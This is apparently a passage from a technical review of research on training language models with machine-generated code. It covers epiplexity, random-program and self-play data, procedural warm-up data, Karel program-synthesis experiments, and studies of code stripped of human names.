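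epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the length of the best model, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable. Random noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model for it is a very short one that gives every outcome the same probability. A file that repeats the same line has little of either.

Finzi and colleagues can't search all possible models, so they estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a model's loss falls in a straight line from 8 to 5 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is half of 3 million, or 1.5 million bits.

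One of their experiments uses cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule calculates a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row:

| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
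|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly reaches its final level | low | low |
| 30 | does not fall | low | high |
| 54 | keeps falling with more training | high | medium |

The three programs are equally long and take equally long to run, yet only one produced data with much for the models to learn. A short search program could produce code that resembles any of these cases. Superoptimized code with many shared idioms would presumably behave like rule 54. If most of the programs relied on tricks that appear nowhere else, the corpus would be closer to rule 30. Nobody seems to have measured which case superoptimized code resembles.

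A high loss therefore doesn't show that a model can learn much from code. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, rejected difficulty as a measure of useful training data because adding random bytes to a predictable sequence makes it harder to predict without adding useful structure. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that code is useful either. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure helps with a particular task.

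### Optimal and bloated code, token by token

Bloated code can have the drawbacks of both rule 15 and rule 30. Copied branches are very easy to predict, while inert code that isn't a copy can be close to random, because neither the task nor selection determines what it contains.

The average loss also gives most of its weight to inert code. In Langdon's typical tree, with 141 effective nodes out of 16,831, reducing the loss by 0.01 bits on each inert node lowers the total loss by 167 bits, about as much as reducing it by 1.2 bits on each effective node. A 1.2-bit reduction is large, because guessing uniformly among the ten possible symbols gives a loss of only 3.3 bits per node.

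Massalin's signum program, by contrast, would break if any of its four instructions were removed. The following table lists what could help a model predict each token. The entries are inferences from how the program works, not results from a trained model.

| Token | What could help predict it |
|---|---|
| `add.l` | how often programs start this way |
| `d0,d0` | the input is in d0, and doubling it moves its sign into the carry |
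| `subx.l` | the carry now holds the sign, and this instruction reads the carry |
| `d1,d1` | subtracting a register from itself leaves only the effect of the carry |
| `negx.l` | mainly the task, since other programs also begin by extracting a sign |
| `d0` | d1 already holds the sign, so anything new has to come from d0 |
| `addx.l` | the previous instruction put its useful result in the carry |
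| `d1,d1` | the answer must end up in d1 |

Compare an invented expression in the style of Langdon's trees:

```
OR(D2, AND(NAND(D0, D4), NOR(NAND(D0, D4), NAND(D0, D4))))
```

| Token | What could help predict it | Needed for the output? |
|---|---|---|
| `OR` | how common each symbol is | no |
| `D2` | how common each symbol is | yes |
| `AND` | how common each symbol is | no |
| `NAND`, `D0`, `D4` | how common each symbol is | no |
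| `NOR` | how common each symbol is | no |
| `NAND`, `D0`, `D4` | copying, once the model recognizes the repeat | no |
| `NAND`, `D0`, `D4` | copying | no |

The expression always outputs D2, so 12 of its 13 tokens are unnecessary. A model can predict its second half well without knowing what any of the functions do, but most of the useful clues for predicting signum depend on what the instructions do to the registers and the carry. A model could also learn from many shortest programs that they contain no wasted instructions, which would help it predict new ones.

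Optimal code should teach more per token than bloated code, but it is much scarcer. At about three tokens per instruction, Bansal and Aiken's roughly 5,100 replacements total at most 46,000 tokens. Three of Langdon's 16,831-node trees contain more. A large model trained on so little text might memorize the programs instead of learning how the instructions work.

### Adding specifications, inputs and outputs

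Much of the uncertainty about a program is uncertainty about its task. Suppose a corpus contains one shortest program for each of the 256 functions of three binary inputs. Identifying one of these programs takes 8 bits on average, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. If the function's output table comes before the program, that learner needs no bits, provided the search that produced the programs always breaks ties the same way. A learner with limited computing power would still have some loss. To reduce it, the learner would have to find shortcuts for the search, which is much closer to learning to program than predicting isolated snippets is.

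If the program comes first instead, followed by an input of −5, the model has to predict signum's output of −1. It can do this by following the program's instructions, which is much easier than finding a program that produces given outputs. The same data therefore teaches a form of execution when the program comes first and a form of program synthesis when the inputs and outputs come first.

Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect with chess. They trained models on games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first makes the task harder, because the model has to recover the moves from the position instead of simply working out the position from the moves. This harder order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, so the models predicted it less well but extracted more structure from it. With little computing power, the two orders gave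 about the same result.

Evidence from human-written code also suggests that pairing helps. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained models on snippets joined to their translations in other programming languages. These models translated and generated code better than models trained without the pairing. Machine-generated code would be paired with a specification or a list of outputs rather than a translation, so the result is only suggestive for that case.

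For bloated code, the order matters even more. Putting the specification first does little to make inert code predictable, since the task doesn't determine it. Putting the outputs last, and computing the loss only on them, would reward the model for working out which parts of the program affect the output. For example, to predict the output of the 13-token expression for every input, the model would have to learn that only D2 affects it. But this would fail for a population that had already solved the multiplexer, because all 500 trees then have the same 64 outputs. A model could memorize those outputs without using the code, so the corpus would need programs that compute many different functions.

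## Experiments with models trained on machine-generated programs

Programs can supply training data in three forms. A model can learn to predict the text of a program, the output the program prints when it runs, or the program together with examples of what it does. Here is one short program in each form:

| Kind of data | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Program text | `+[.++]` |
| Output | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … |
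| Program with examples | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … and then `+[.++]` |

In this minimal language, `+` adds 1 to a memory cell, `.` prints the cell, and brackets repeat the code between them until the cell reaches zero. A model trained only on the programs' outputs, not their code, can't learn to write the language. It can still learn ways of predicting that are useful elsewhere.

The experiments whose training data comes closest to having no human structure mostly use random programs. None of them trained a general code model on superoptimized or evolved code alone. Parra's small models learned from assembly and machine code as text, but a compiler had generated that code from human-written functions.

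### Outputs of random programs

The theory behind training on outputs goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal method of prediction. Imagine feeding random bits to a computer as its program. The probability that the output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. This is a universal program prior, a distribution over all programs of a general-purpose language that gives shorter programs more weight. Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol by discarding every program that contradicts the data so far and weighing the forecasts of the rest. If the data come from a process that a 1,000-bit program can describe, the expected squared errors of this method add up to at most 1,000 · ln 2, or 693, however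 long the sequence is.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. But sampling from a limited version is easy. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs. A model achieves the lowest possible loss on such data if it predicts as Solomonoff's method would under the same limits. Real networks only approximate this because their capacity is limited and training is imperfect, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out.

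Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and all of them beat a reference value calculated from the programs that produced the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers, the type of network behind current language models, showed only a small gain in accuracy. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that program-generated data has a disadvantage compared with human text, which naturally suits the tasks people want done. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but is extremely unlikely to.

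One remedy is to make interesting programs more likely. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the prior stays universal as long as every program keeps some probability. In their programming language, better sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They also hope to shift the distribution towards outputs that fit human tasks, but that would add information about people to data that otherwise contains almost none.

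*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used random neural networks instead of random programs. Each network turns a string of random characters into a partly predictable one, which then goes back into a pool for other random networks to transform. Computation adds structure to the random characters, though it can't add information. After training on about 20 million of these strings, a transformer predicted Wikipedia, a German book, a JavaScript library and the code of the Linux kernel better than chance without having seen any of them. On these real texts it also did better than a simple model that counts which characters follow which in the same passage. It did worse than the simple model on most of the artificial test sets, even though some of them have very simple rules.

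Bloem also tried random programs like those of Grau-Moya and colleagues, with up to 250 times the original limits on length, memory and running time. Random networks were still the better source of training data. One possible reason is that graphics processors run networks much faster, so each string gets more computation in the same time. Another is that random networks happen to produce patterns more like those of natural language. Bloem argues that a model trained this way cannot contain sensitive data or social biases learned from data. This is nearly true, but Bloem used some of the real texts to choose training settings.

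### A generator that learns which programs to write

In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues replaced the fixed prior with a second model, a generator that writes programs for the learner. Both models are transformers that start from random weights. In each round, the generator writes about a thousand programs, an interpreter runs them, and the learner trains for one step on predicting their outputs. The generator then gets a reward for each program. Each batch also contains programs from earlier rounds and mutated copies of successful ones, each with one instruction inserted, deleted or replaced, much as in genetic programming.

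The language has eight basic instructions, and every string of them runs, because unmatched brackets do nothing. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for patterns such as clearing a cell or moving a value to a neighboring cell. They chose these patterns partly because people often use them in this language, so the setup includes a little human programming practice.

The reward has to favor programs from which the learner can still learn. Since mere difficulty would favor random bytes, Cowsik and colleagues compare each program with what the learner has recently managed to learn:

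r = | Σ gᵢ · sᵢ · dᵢ |

Here dᵢ is how far the learner's i-th parameter has moved since the halfway point of training so far, gᵢ is how strongly that parameter affects the loss on the program's output, and sᵢ is a scaling factor from the training algorithm. For a learner with only two parameters, which have moved by 3 and 0, a program with g = (0.5, 0.1) scores 1.5 before scaling. A program with g = (0, 0.5) scores zero, because predicting it would require changes unrelated to the learner's recent progress. A program the learner already predicts well scores almost zero, because all its g values are close to zero.

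Cowsik and colleagues tested the reward on models with a million parameters. The table gives the loss in bits per byte on human-written data that neither model had trained on. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would give a loss of 8 bits per byte.

| Choice of programs | C source code | English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with the reward | 4.16 | 5.34 |
| Generator with rewards shuffled among programs | 4.79 | 5.96 |
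| Fixed universal program prior | 7.92 | 7.75 |
| Generator with the reward reversed | 10.60 | 10.62 |

Training on the fixed prior was hardly better than guessing. More surprisingly, training with shuffled rewards, which are no longer matched to the programs that earned them, still achieved most of the improvement over the fixed prior. Much of the benefit may therefore come from other parts of the system, such as mutation and the replay of earlier programs.

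The largest models had 24.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained on up to 34 billion bytes of program output. Their loss on text, images, speech, music and code fell predictably with computing power C:

L = E + A · C^(−b)

E is the level that the loss approaches, and b determines how fast it gets there. For C source code b was 0.116, so ten times as much computing power removes about 23% of the remaining gap between the loss and E. Cowsik and colleagues cite a value of 0.17 for models trained directly on code, which corresponds to 32%. The exponents for the other kinds of data mostly matched or exceeded those from direct training, so code was one of the weaker cases. A similar exponent doesn't imply a similar loss, because E can be much higher for a model that has never seen human-written code.

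Natural data had some influence on the experiment. Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rate and a few other settings based on the loss on web text and human DNA, which may have favored models that suit text.

### Why a fixed prior teaches so little

Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs from the universal program prior and searched the outputs for five kinds of number sequence. They found 1,526 arithmetic sequences, which grow by a constant amount, or about one per 107,000 programs. They found no geometric, Fibonacci-like, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator had produced all four missing kinds by round 512, after roughly half a million new programs. One of its programs, `+[.L>]`, prints the geometric sequence 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, where `L` is the shortcut for clearing a cell and adding three times its value to the next one.

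These programs are only a few symbols long, so the prior gives them far more weight than it gives any particular long program. They are still rare because most random strings of instructions print nothing interesting. A universal prior contains every pattern that a computer can produce, but training a model on a limited budget will cover very few of them.

Data from a narrower source can work better. Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on strings from random probabilistic grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings. For example, a grammar might replace S with `a S b` half the time and with `a b` otherwise, which gives strings such as `aabb` and `aaabbb`. The grammars used between 2 and 16 different byte values and at most eight different replaceable symbols. Models trained on these strings did better on text and code than models trained with the researchers' own method, which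 they call self-play, but much worse on images, music and speech.

The likely reason is that text and code both consist of parts nested inside other parts, and grammars produce only this kind of structure. The particular grammars were random, but people chose to use grammars because they already knew that language is structured this way. That choice reveals little about people, and it improved code prediction more than everything the generator discovered.

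Self-play taught more general skills. Given enough examples in its input, the learner was almost 100% accurate at reversing a string, looking up a value in a list of pairs, and tracking a stack (a pile of items in which the last one added is the first one removed). When adding two numbers, it improved in stages. It got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right after about four examples and began to get the upper half right after eight. The models trained on grammars or on the fixed prior could not learn the full set of these tasks.

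### Procedural data as a warm-up

Models can also be trained on artificial data before human data. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with text, images and audio, but not code. A model that started from self-play needed 320 million bytes of audio instead of 496 million before it stopped improving, and 421 million bytes of images instead of 588 million. By the end, much of the difference in loss had disappeared.

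Earlier studies used simpler data that people had designed by hand. In *Between circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained models on formal languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets, before training them on natural language. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) reports that this let a one-billion-parameter model reach the same final loss on natural language with 33% fewer tokens. It also reports that Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues reached the same loss with 55% to 86% of the original data in *Procedural pretraining* (2026).

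PRECOCIAL, published in October 2026, automates the design of such data. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a Python program that prints strings of letters, digits, brackets and other symbols according to a set of rules. A small transformer trains on these strings and then on a sample of real data. The program's score is the transformer's loss on held-out real data. Claude then rewrites the program, and the search keeps the new version if it scores at least as well, trying ten programs in all. To save computing time, the same transformer continues training from one accepted program to the next.

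Gu and colleagues compared the resulting programs by training new models on each kind of warm-up data for the same number of steps, and then for 10,000 steps on one of two collections of human-written Python. The table gives the perplexity per byte, where lower is better.

| Warm-up data | CodeParrot | CodeSearchNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best program from the search | 3.207 | 3.996 |
| Hand-written rules | 3.298 | 4.495 |
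| Jiang and colleagues' generators | 3.388 | 4.766 |
| None | 3.204 | 5.511 |

On CodeSearchNet the warm-up saved almost half a bit per byte. On CodeParrot it made no difference, and both kinds of hand-designed data made the model slightly worse than no warm-up. It is unclear why two collections of Python code gave such different results, although the scores on CodeSearchNet also varied more from run to run.

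These models have only 0.69 million parameters, and the benefit may not carry over to larger ones. On Wikipedia articles, the improvement over no warm-up fell from 1.25 points of perplexity for a model with 0.15 million parameters to 0.20 for one with 3.36 million, though with three runs per size neither figure is reliable. The larger model had a bigger lead early in training but lost it sooner. The lead also shrank with more training on real data, from 1.69 points after 2,000 steps to 0.31 after 20,000, averaged over the two Python collections and two English ones.

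PRECOCIAL's data also has a human source, since Claude learned from human text. Claude's instructions included a few hundred bytes of the real data, and the rules it wrote for code had names like `func_def` and `try_catch`. An automatic check rejected any program that printed common English words, but it couldn't remove Claude's knowledge of how people arrange code.

Examples of the target task may not have been necessary. Gu and colleagues ran one search for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, without showing Claude any of the puzzles. Models trained on the resulting data solved 19.6% of the puzzles, against 21.6% when Claude had seen examples, though both figures varied widely between runs. Programs from the ordinary Blocksworld search also prepared models for Python about as well as programs from searches on the Python collections. Much of the benefit seems to have come from general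 patterns, such as nesting and keeping track of a changing state. A search with random mutations instead of Claude was cleaner but less effective, because it could only remove, duplicate or reweight existing rules.

### Random programs with examples

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. Each program was a random sequence of six to ten instructions, using only five kinds: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. Each training text showed five random grids before and after a program had run, followed by the program. There are about 12 million such sequences, so the training set contained at most about 4% of them.

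Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from random weights, using only next-token prediction. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids. For the first half of training, it was right only about 10% of the time, and at one point it answered every request with a program that picked up a marker nine times. It then produced more varied programs, but accuracy rose only to 25%, and most of the improvement came in the last quarter of training.

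The training texts never showed the grid partway through a program. To test whether the model still represented the robot's state, Jin and Rinard trained probes, small networks that take the model's internal activity as input. The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position, and whether it was facing an obstacle after each instruction the model wrote. In the second half of the model's training, the probes' accuracy rose almost exactly in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

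A probe might, however, compute the robot's position itself from a list of instructions stored in the model. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean and training new probes to predict the robot's position under the new meanings. If the model stored only the list, the new probes should be as accurate as the old ones.

| Meaning of the instructions | Simplest probe | Largest probe |
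|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right exchanged | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| All five changed | 53.1% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse, so the model must represent something about what the instructions do. The differences are small for the largest probe, which could probably compute part of the answer itself. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn some of a language's meaning from machine-generated programs with no comments, functions or chosen names. The programs also had no loops or conditions, so each instruction ran once.

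*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) used a fuller version of Karel with branching. Its model learned from 35,000 random programs, averaging about 18 tokens, and from recordings of what they did. The researchers generated these programs without reference to any task, then used what the model had learned to search for programs that solve particular tasks.

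### The distribution of random programs

A high score on random programs can be misleading, because the test programs usually come from the same generator as the training programs. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) examined a model for the full Karel language that was correct on 73.52% of its standard test. They kept the test programs but generated new grids with a more even mix of sizes, walls and markers, and accuracy fell to 27.9%. On grids where 85% of the cells held markers, mostly in large piles, accuracy fell to 0.04%.

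Changing the programs had a similar effect. The model solved 0.64% of tasks that needed nested loops, which were rare in its training data. It also did poorly on very easy programs, getting 16% right when they had one instruction, compared with 73% when they had eight. The cause seems to be that the generator gave every training program at least two actions, including at least one move, and the model learned this pattern as if it were a rule of the language.

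Shin and colleagues proposed making the training data more even. Someone lists the features that matter, such as the number of markers or the depth of nesting, and a filter then keeps each example with a probability of roughly

(share of the rarest value) / (share of this example's value)

If 90% of programs have no nested loops and 10% do, the filter keeps one in nine of the first group and all of the second, leaving equal numbers of each. Training the same model on a more even mix of grids raised its score on marker-filled grids from 0.04% to 68.99%. The method depends on a person noticing which features matter. Adding extra programs made up only of actions raised accuracy on single instructions from 16% to only 20%.

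DeepCoder, an early system for writing short programs that process lists of numbers, was trained on machine-generated programs. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, describe how its developers enumerated programs up to a fixed length, removed those with obvious flaws such as redundant variables, and ran the rest on random inputs to produce examples. The few examples that people had written for such systems contained many more small positive numbers. Suh and Timen therefore used an evolutionary search to find ranges of inputs on which a later system of this kind failed, and added examples from those ranges to its training data. The retrained system did better than the alternatives on tests designed to resemble human examples.

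Those tests were artificial. For real tasks, Suh and Timen cite a 2016 system by Parisotto and colleagues that learned to write text-editing programs from random examples. It solved 97% of its artificial tasks but 38% of 238 real ones. A year later, Devlin and colleagues reached 92% on the same real tasks with similar random data and a better model. Training on random programs can prepare a model for real work, at least in a small language designed for that work, but testing it on more random programs doesn't show whether it is prepared.

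Superoptimized and evolved code would raise the same problem. Massalin's tool and Souper produce code without branches, so a model trained on their programs would have little chance to learn loops. A population evolved on a single task would offer even less variety.

### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model can learn into two parts. Universal structure consists of regularities that many kinds of data share, such as copying, repetition and nesting. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world or dataset. They propose that the loss on natural data depends on both:

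L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information in the training data, D_u the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play adds only universal structure, so the last term shrinks as training continues but the term with D_c stays the same. Ordinary training data adds both, which could explain why a warm-up mostly saves time. The model would eventually have learned the same universal structure from the real data.

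The formula is a proposal, and Cowsik and colleagues did not measure D_c and D_u separately. But it fits what happens when a model that was not trained on human code processes a function like `count_active_users`. Such a model can learn from other data that an opening bracket usually has a matching closing one, and that a string which has appeared twice will probably appear again. It could therefore predict the later uses of `users` fairly well, but not the first. It also could not have learned that `int` is a type or that `/*` opens a comment in C.

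Some contingent information, however, is about machines rather than people. The fact that `subx` subtracts the carry is specific to one family of processors, so self-play in a different language would never teach it. But a model could learn it from superoptimized programs for those processors, just as Jin and Rinard's model learned what Karel's instructions do from random programs. Machine-generated code could therefore teach a model about an instruction set without teaching it about its users.

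Which programs people need also depends on the work they happen to do. Parisotto and colleagues' system was trained on many text-editing programs, but not in the proportions or with the kinds of input that occur in real work. A developer could correct this by matching the training tasks more closely to real ones, which would add information to the corpus about what people do with their computers.

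## What is lost when code has no human names or decomposition

Researchers have studied this loss in two ways. Some take a model trained on ordinary code and test it on code without names or comments. This measures how much the model relies on those features, but a model that had never seen descriptive names might lose less, because it would have had to learn without them. Others change the training data and test what the model learns. Only the second kind of study gives direct evidence on whether machine-generated code could train a model. Most of the evidence about names comes from the first kind, and none of the studies below removed the division of code into functions.

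### Testing models on code without names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in two collections of Python programs without changing what the programs do. ClassEval contains classes (groups of related functions and data) that resemble ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests. Four language models summarized the code, and GPT-4o scored each summary from 0 to 100 against a reference. In a second task, the models predicted what the more complex programs would output. Each cell shows the score with the original names and then without them:

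| Model | Summaries of classes | Summaries of contest code | Output of contest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 | 82.9 → 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 99.3 → 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 99.3 → 98.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 80.2 → 65.3 |

Names mattered most for the classes in ClassEval. One of them implements the game Minesweeper, and GPT-4o recognized the game when the code kept its original names. Without them, it described line by line how the code updates a grid. Names mattered less in contest programs because they were already very short, with a median length of about two characters compared with eight in ClassEval, and because the algorithms are standard enough to recognize from the code alone.

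The drop in output prediction is more surprising, because names have no effect on output. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help a model recall a program and its output from training data. To test this, they gave the contest programs new inputs for which the old outputs were wrong. GPT-4o still gave the old output 13 times when the code had its original names, 5 times when the names were strings of similar-looking characters, and twice when they were misleading. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output. Some of the accuracy that models lose without names therefore came from recalling programs rather than understanding them.

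A name can also lead a model to answer without working through the code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. Asked for the program's output, a small language model applied the formula for binomial coefficients from memory, which works only if the method does what its name suggests. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that misleading names often bias a model's answers towards the wrong meaning. Changing the instructions or fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller dataset) did not remove the problem.

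However, models don't depend on names for everything. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models still recognized most implementations of known algorithms after the researchers gave everything random names. Their precision improved, possibly because they could no longer mistake a method for one particular sorting algorithm just because it was called `sort`.

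### Training models on altered code

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, altered the training data instead. They had GPT-4o-mini write 120,000 answers to programming tasks in ten languages, then made altered copies of the whole set. In some copies they changed what they call meaning, for example by replacing names with placeholders like `var_4`, deleting comments, or substituting nonsense words for keywords like `if`. In others they changed what they call structure, by removing all whitespace or rewriting the programs as pseudocode or flowcharts. In 3,331 experiments, they fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these copies and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics and code.

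Nearly every change made the models worse, but changes to structure did more damage than changes to meaning, especially in mathematics and code. Models often did about as well with copies that people would find hard to read or misleading as with copies that had only small edits. This suggests that a model can learn from code without descriptive names, but the experiment provides little evidence about functions, because "structure" here means layout and syntax. Removing all whitespace destroys the syntax of a Python program, whereas superoptimized code has regular syntax.

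The models had also learned from human text and code before the experiment, so placeholders in the new data could not remove what they had already learned about names. Because the smaller models often failed to produce code that runs, the programs were graded by GPT-4o-mini, which may have rewarded code that only looked right.

Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, trained models from random starting weights. Their obfuscator replaced up to 90% of the names in a program with labels such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_3`. Two sets of models each trained on 272 billion tokens. The ordinary models saw two copies of a collection of human-written code, along with English text. For the ObscuraCoder models, Paul and colleagues replaced more than half of that code with 30 billion tokens of obfuscated code and 58 billion tokens of programs paired with their obfuscated versions. The largest models,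 with 2.8 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Test | Ordinary model | ObscuraCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that use libraries, correct on first try | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Code completion in five languages, correct on first try | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Completion after changes to the prompt's syntax | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Summaries of code changes (word-pair overlap with human ones) | 12.9 | 14.2 |

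Nameless code evidently doesn't spoil a training corpus, but this result doesn't show that it is enough by itself, since ObscuraCoder was also trained on 64 billion tokens of ordinary code and a great deal of English. Much of the gain may come from the human names. Paul and colleagues trained another model on the obfuscated code, but only to supply the missing names. It scored 13.2% on the library test and 20.3% on code completion, achieving more than half of ObscuraCoder's improvement on each. Working out that `FUNC_3` should be called `count_active_users` requires understanding what the function does, so names can serve as ready-made exercises in reading code, which a corpus that never had names can't provide.

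In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) show how easily a test can exaggerate the loss. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code. After training on ordinary human-written code, the model solved 58.7% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. After training on code that a language model had rewritten to follow official style guides, it solved only 5.6%, although its score on HumanEval, a similar test, was higher, at 40.9% versus 28.7%. MBPP's tests call functions by unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. The second model had learned to write `is_power_of_two`, so its function would fail even if the logic was correct. A model trained without any human names would fail many standard tests for the same reason, so a fair test would have to run its code without relying on names.

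Compiled code is closer to what a superoptimizer produces, but models of it usually also draw on human-written code. The survey *Language Models for Code Optimization* (2025) describes a team that made a model better at compiler optimization by training it on assembly and a compiler's intermediate code. The team started from Code Llama, which had already learned to program from human-written code. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) describes models of assembly that also learned from the original source code, or from explanations that a language model wrote after reading that code. Parra's small models learned from compiled code alone, but Parra compared them with brain activity, not with other programmers' work.

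### Code and general reasoning

Human-written code might also teach skills beyond programming that a replacement would also have to teach. In *To Code or Not to Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues reported that models did best overall when about a quarter of their training data was code, but did much worse on tasks that require knowledge when more than three quarters was code. High-quality synthetic code helped more than large amounts of code from the web. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) separated the effect of adding code from the effect of having less text by varying the amount of code in two settings, one with the total amount of data fixed and one with the amount of text fixed. *How code helps different tasks?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as finding gains in mathematics and formally structured tasks, but losses on other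 tasks involving language and knowledge.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* that much of the benefit of training on code comes from the text around it. Aryabumi and colleagues had counted web formats like HTML and Markdown as code, which contain a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues therefore separated standalone programs, without comments or explanations, from documents that mix code and language. They trained models from scratch on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, with and without the standalone programs. When they removed the programs, they replaced them with more of everything else.

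Training on the programs made the models much better at programming but 14.38% worse at mathematics on average. Scores on easy school problems barely changed, while scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were 22.64% lower. This means that the same number of tokens of other data would have been more useful for mathematics, not that code damages mathematical ability. In a later experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the mathematical text with more structured worked solutions and raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%.

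If they are right, bare human-written programs don't teach much general reasoning, so a corpus of bare programs loses little of it by being machine-generated. It does lack explanations. The programs they tested presumably kept their human-chosen names, though, so the experiment didn't test nameless code.

Other results are mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models whose training data was 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score much lower on two tests of physical common sense (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and somewhat higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). These are only correlations across nine mixtures of data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned six models on small sets of Python programs. Average question-answering scores rose for all six, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, while mathematics and programming scores rose for some models and fell for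 others. Question answering also improved with each of ten kinds of program, from string processing to dynamic programming, which makes it doubtful that the gain depended on what the programs compute.

In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the complexity of training code affects a model's reasoning. They sorted programs into five levels of complexity, by counting either lines or possible paths through the code, and fine-tuned models on each level and on a mixture. Reasoning scores tended to peak at middling complexity. If that holds generally, machine-generated code may be less useful for training, since a superoptimized program with no branches has the fewest possible paths and a bloated one can have millions of lines. The paper's main figure is weak evidence, however. Training on a single level beat the mixture in 83% of experiments, but with five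 levels and one mixture, one of the levels would score best five times out of six, or 83% of the time, by chance alone.

Training a language model on abstract data before text can improve its reasoning, even when that data contains no human names. Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026) found in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* that using 1% of a small model's training tokens for this warm-up raised scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require several facts in sequence, but didn't consistently help with comparing independent facts. Mixing the same data into the text worked far less well, and adding it at the end removed the benefit. The models still needed the text to learn what the questions meant.

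### Losses by capability

A model trained only on machine-generated code could not understand a request in English, because it would never have seen any English. Gupta and colleagues show that even human-written code is not enough. They had a language model write 1,488 requests of the kind developers make, such as finding a bug or adding a feature. Their models answered these requests, and a language model compared the answers with those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The model with extra training on ordinary code never won a comparison, even after 600 billion tokens, while a model trained on 200 billion tokens of artificial requests and answers won 6.73% of comparisons. In *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026), training on both code and natural language also helped models write code from descriptions. Instead of a request in English, a domain-restricted model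 would need a formal specification or examples, like the pairs of grids that Jin and Rinard gave their model.

To use an existing library, a model must know the names of its functions, which it can't derive from first principles. For example, it can't learn from practicing arithmetic that Python programmers load arrays from a package called `numpy`. ObscuraCoder improved at using libraries when Paul and colleagues also hid the names of imported packages in about a quarter of the obfuscated programs, but it saw the real names elsewhere. We can safely infer that a model trained without any human-written code would fail to use existing libraries by name. Developers could give it a numbered list of library functions with a formal specification for each, but few libraries have such specifications, so someone would have to write them.

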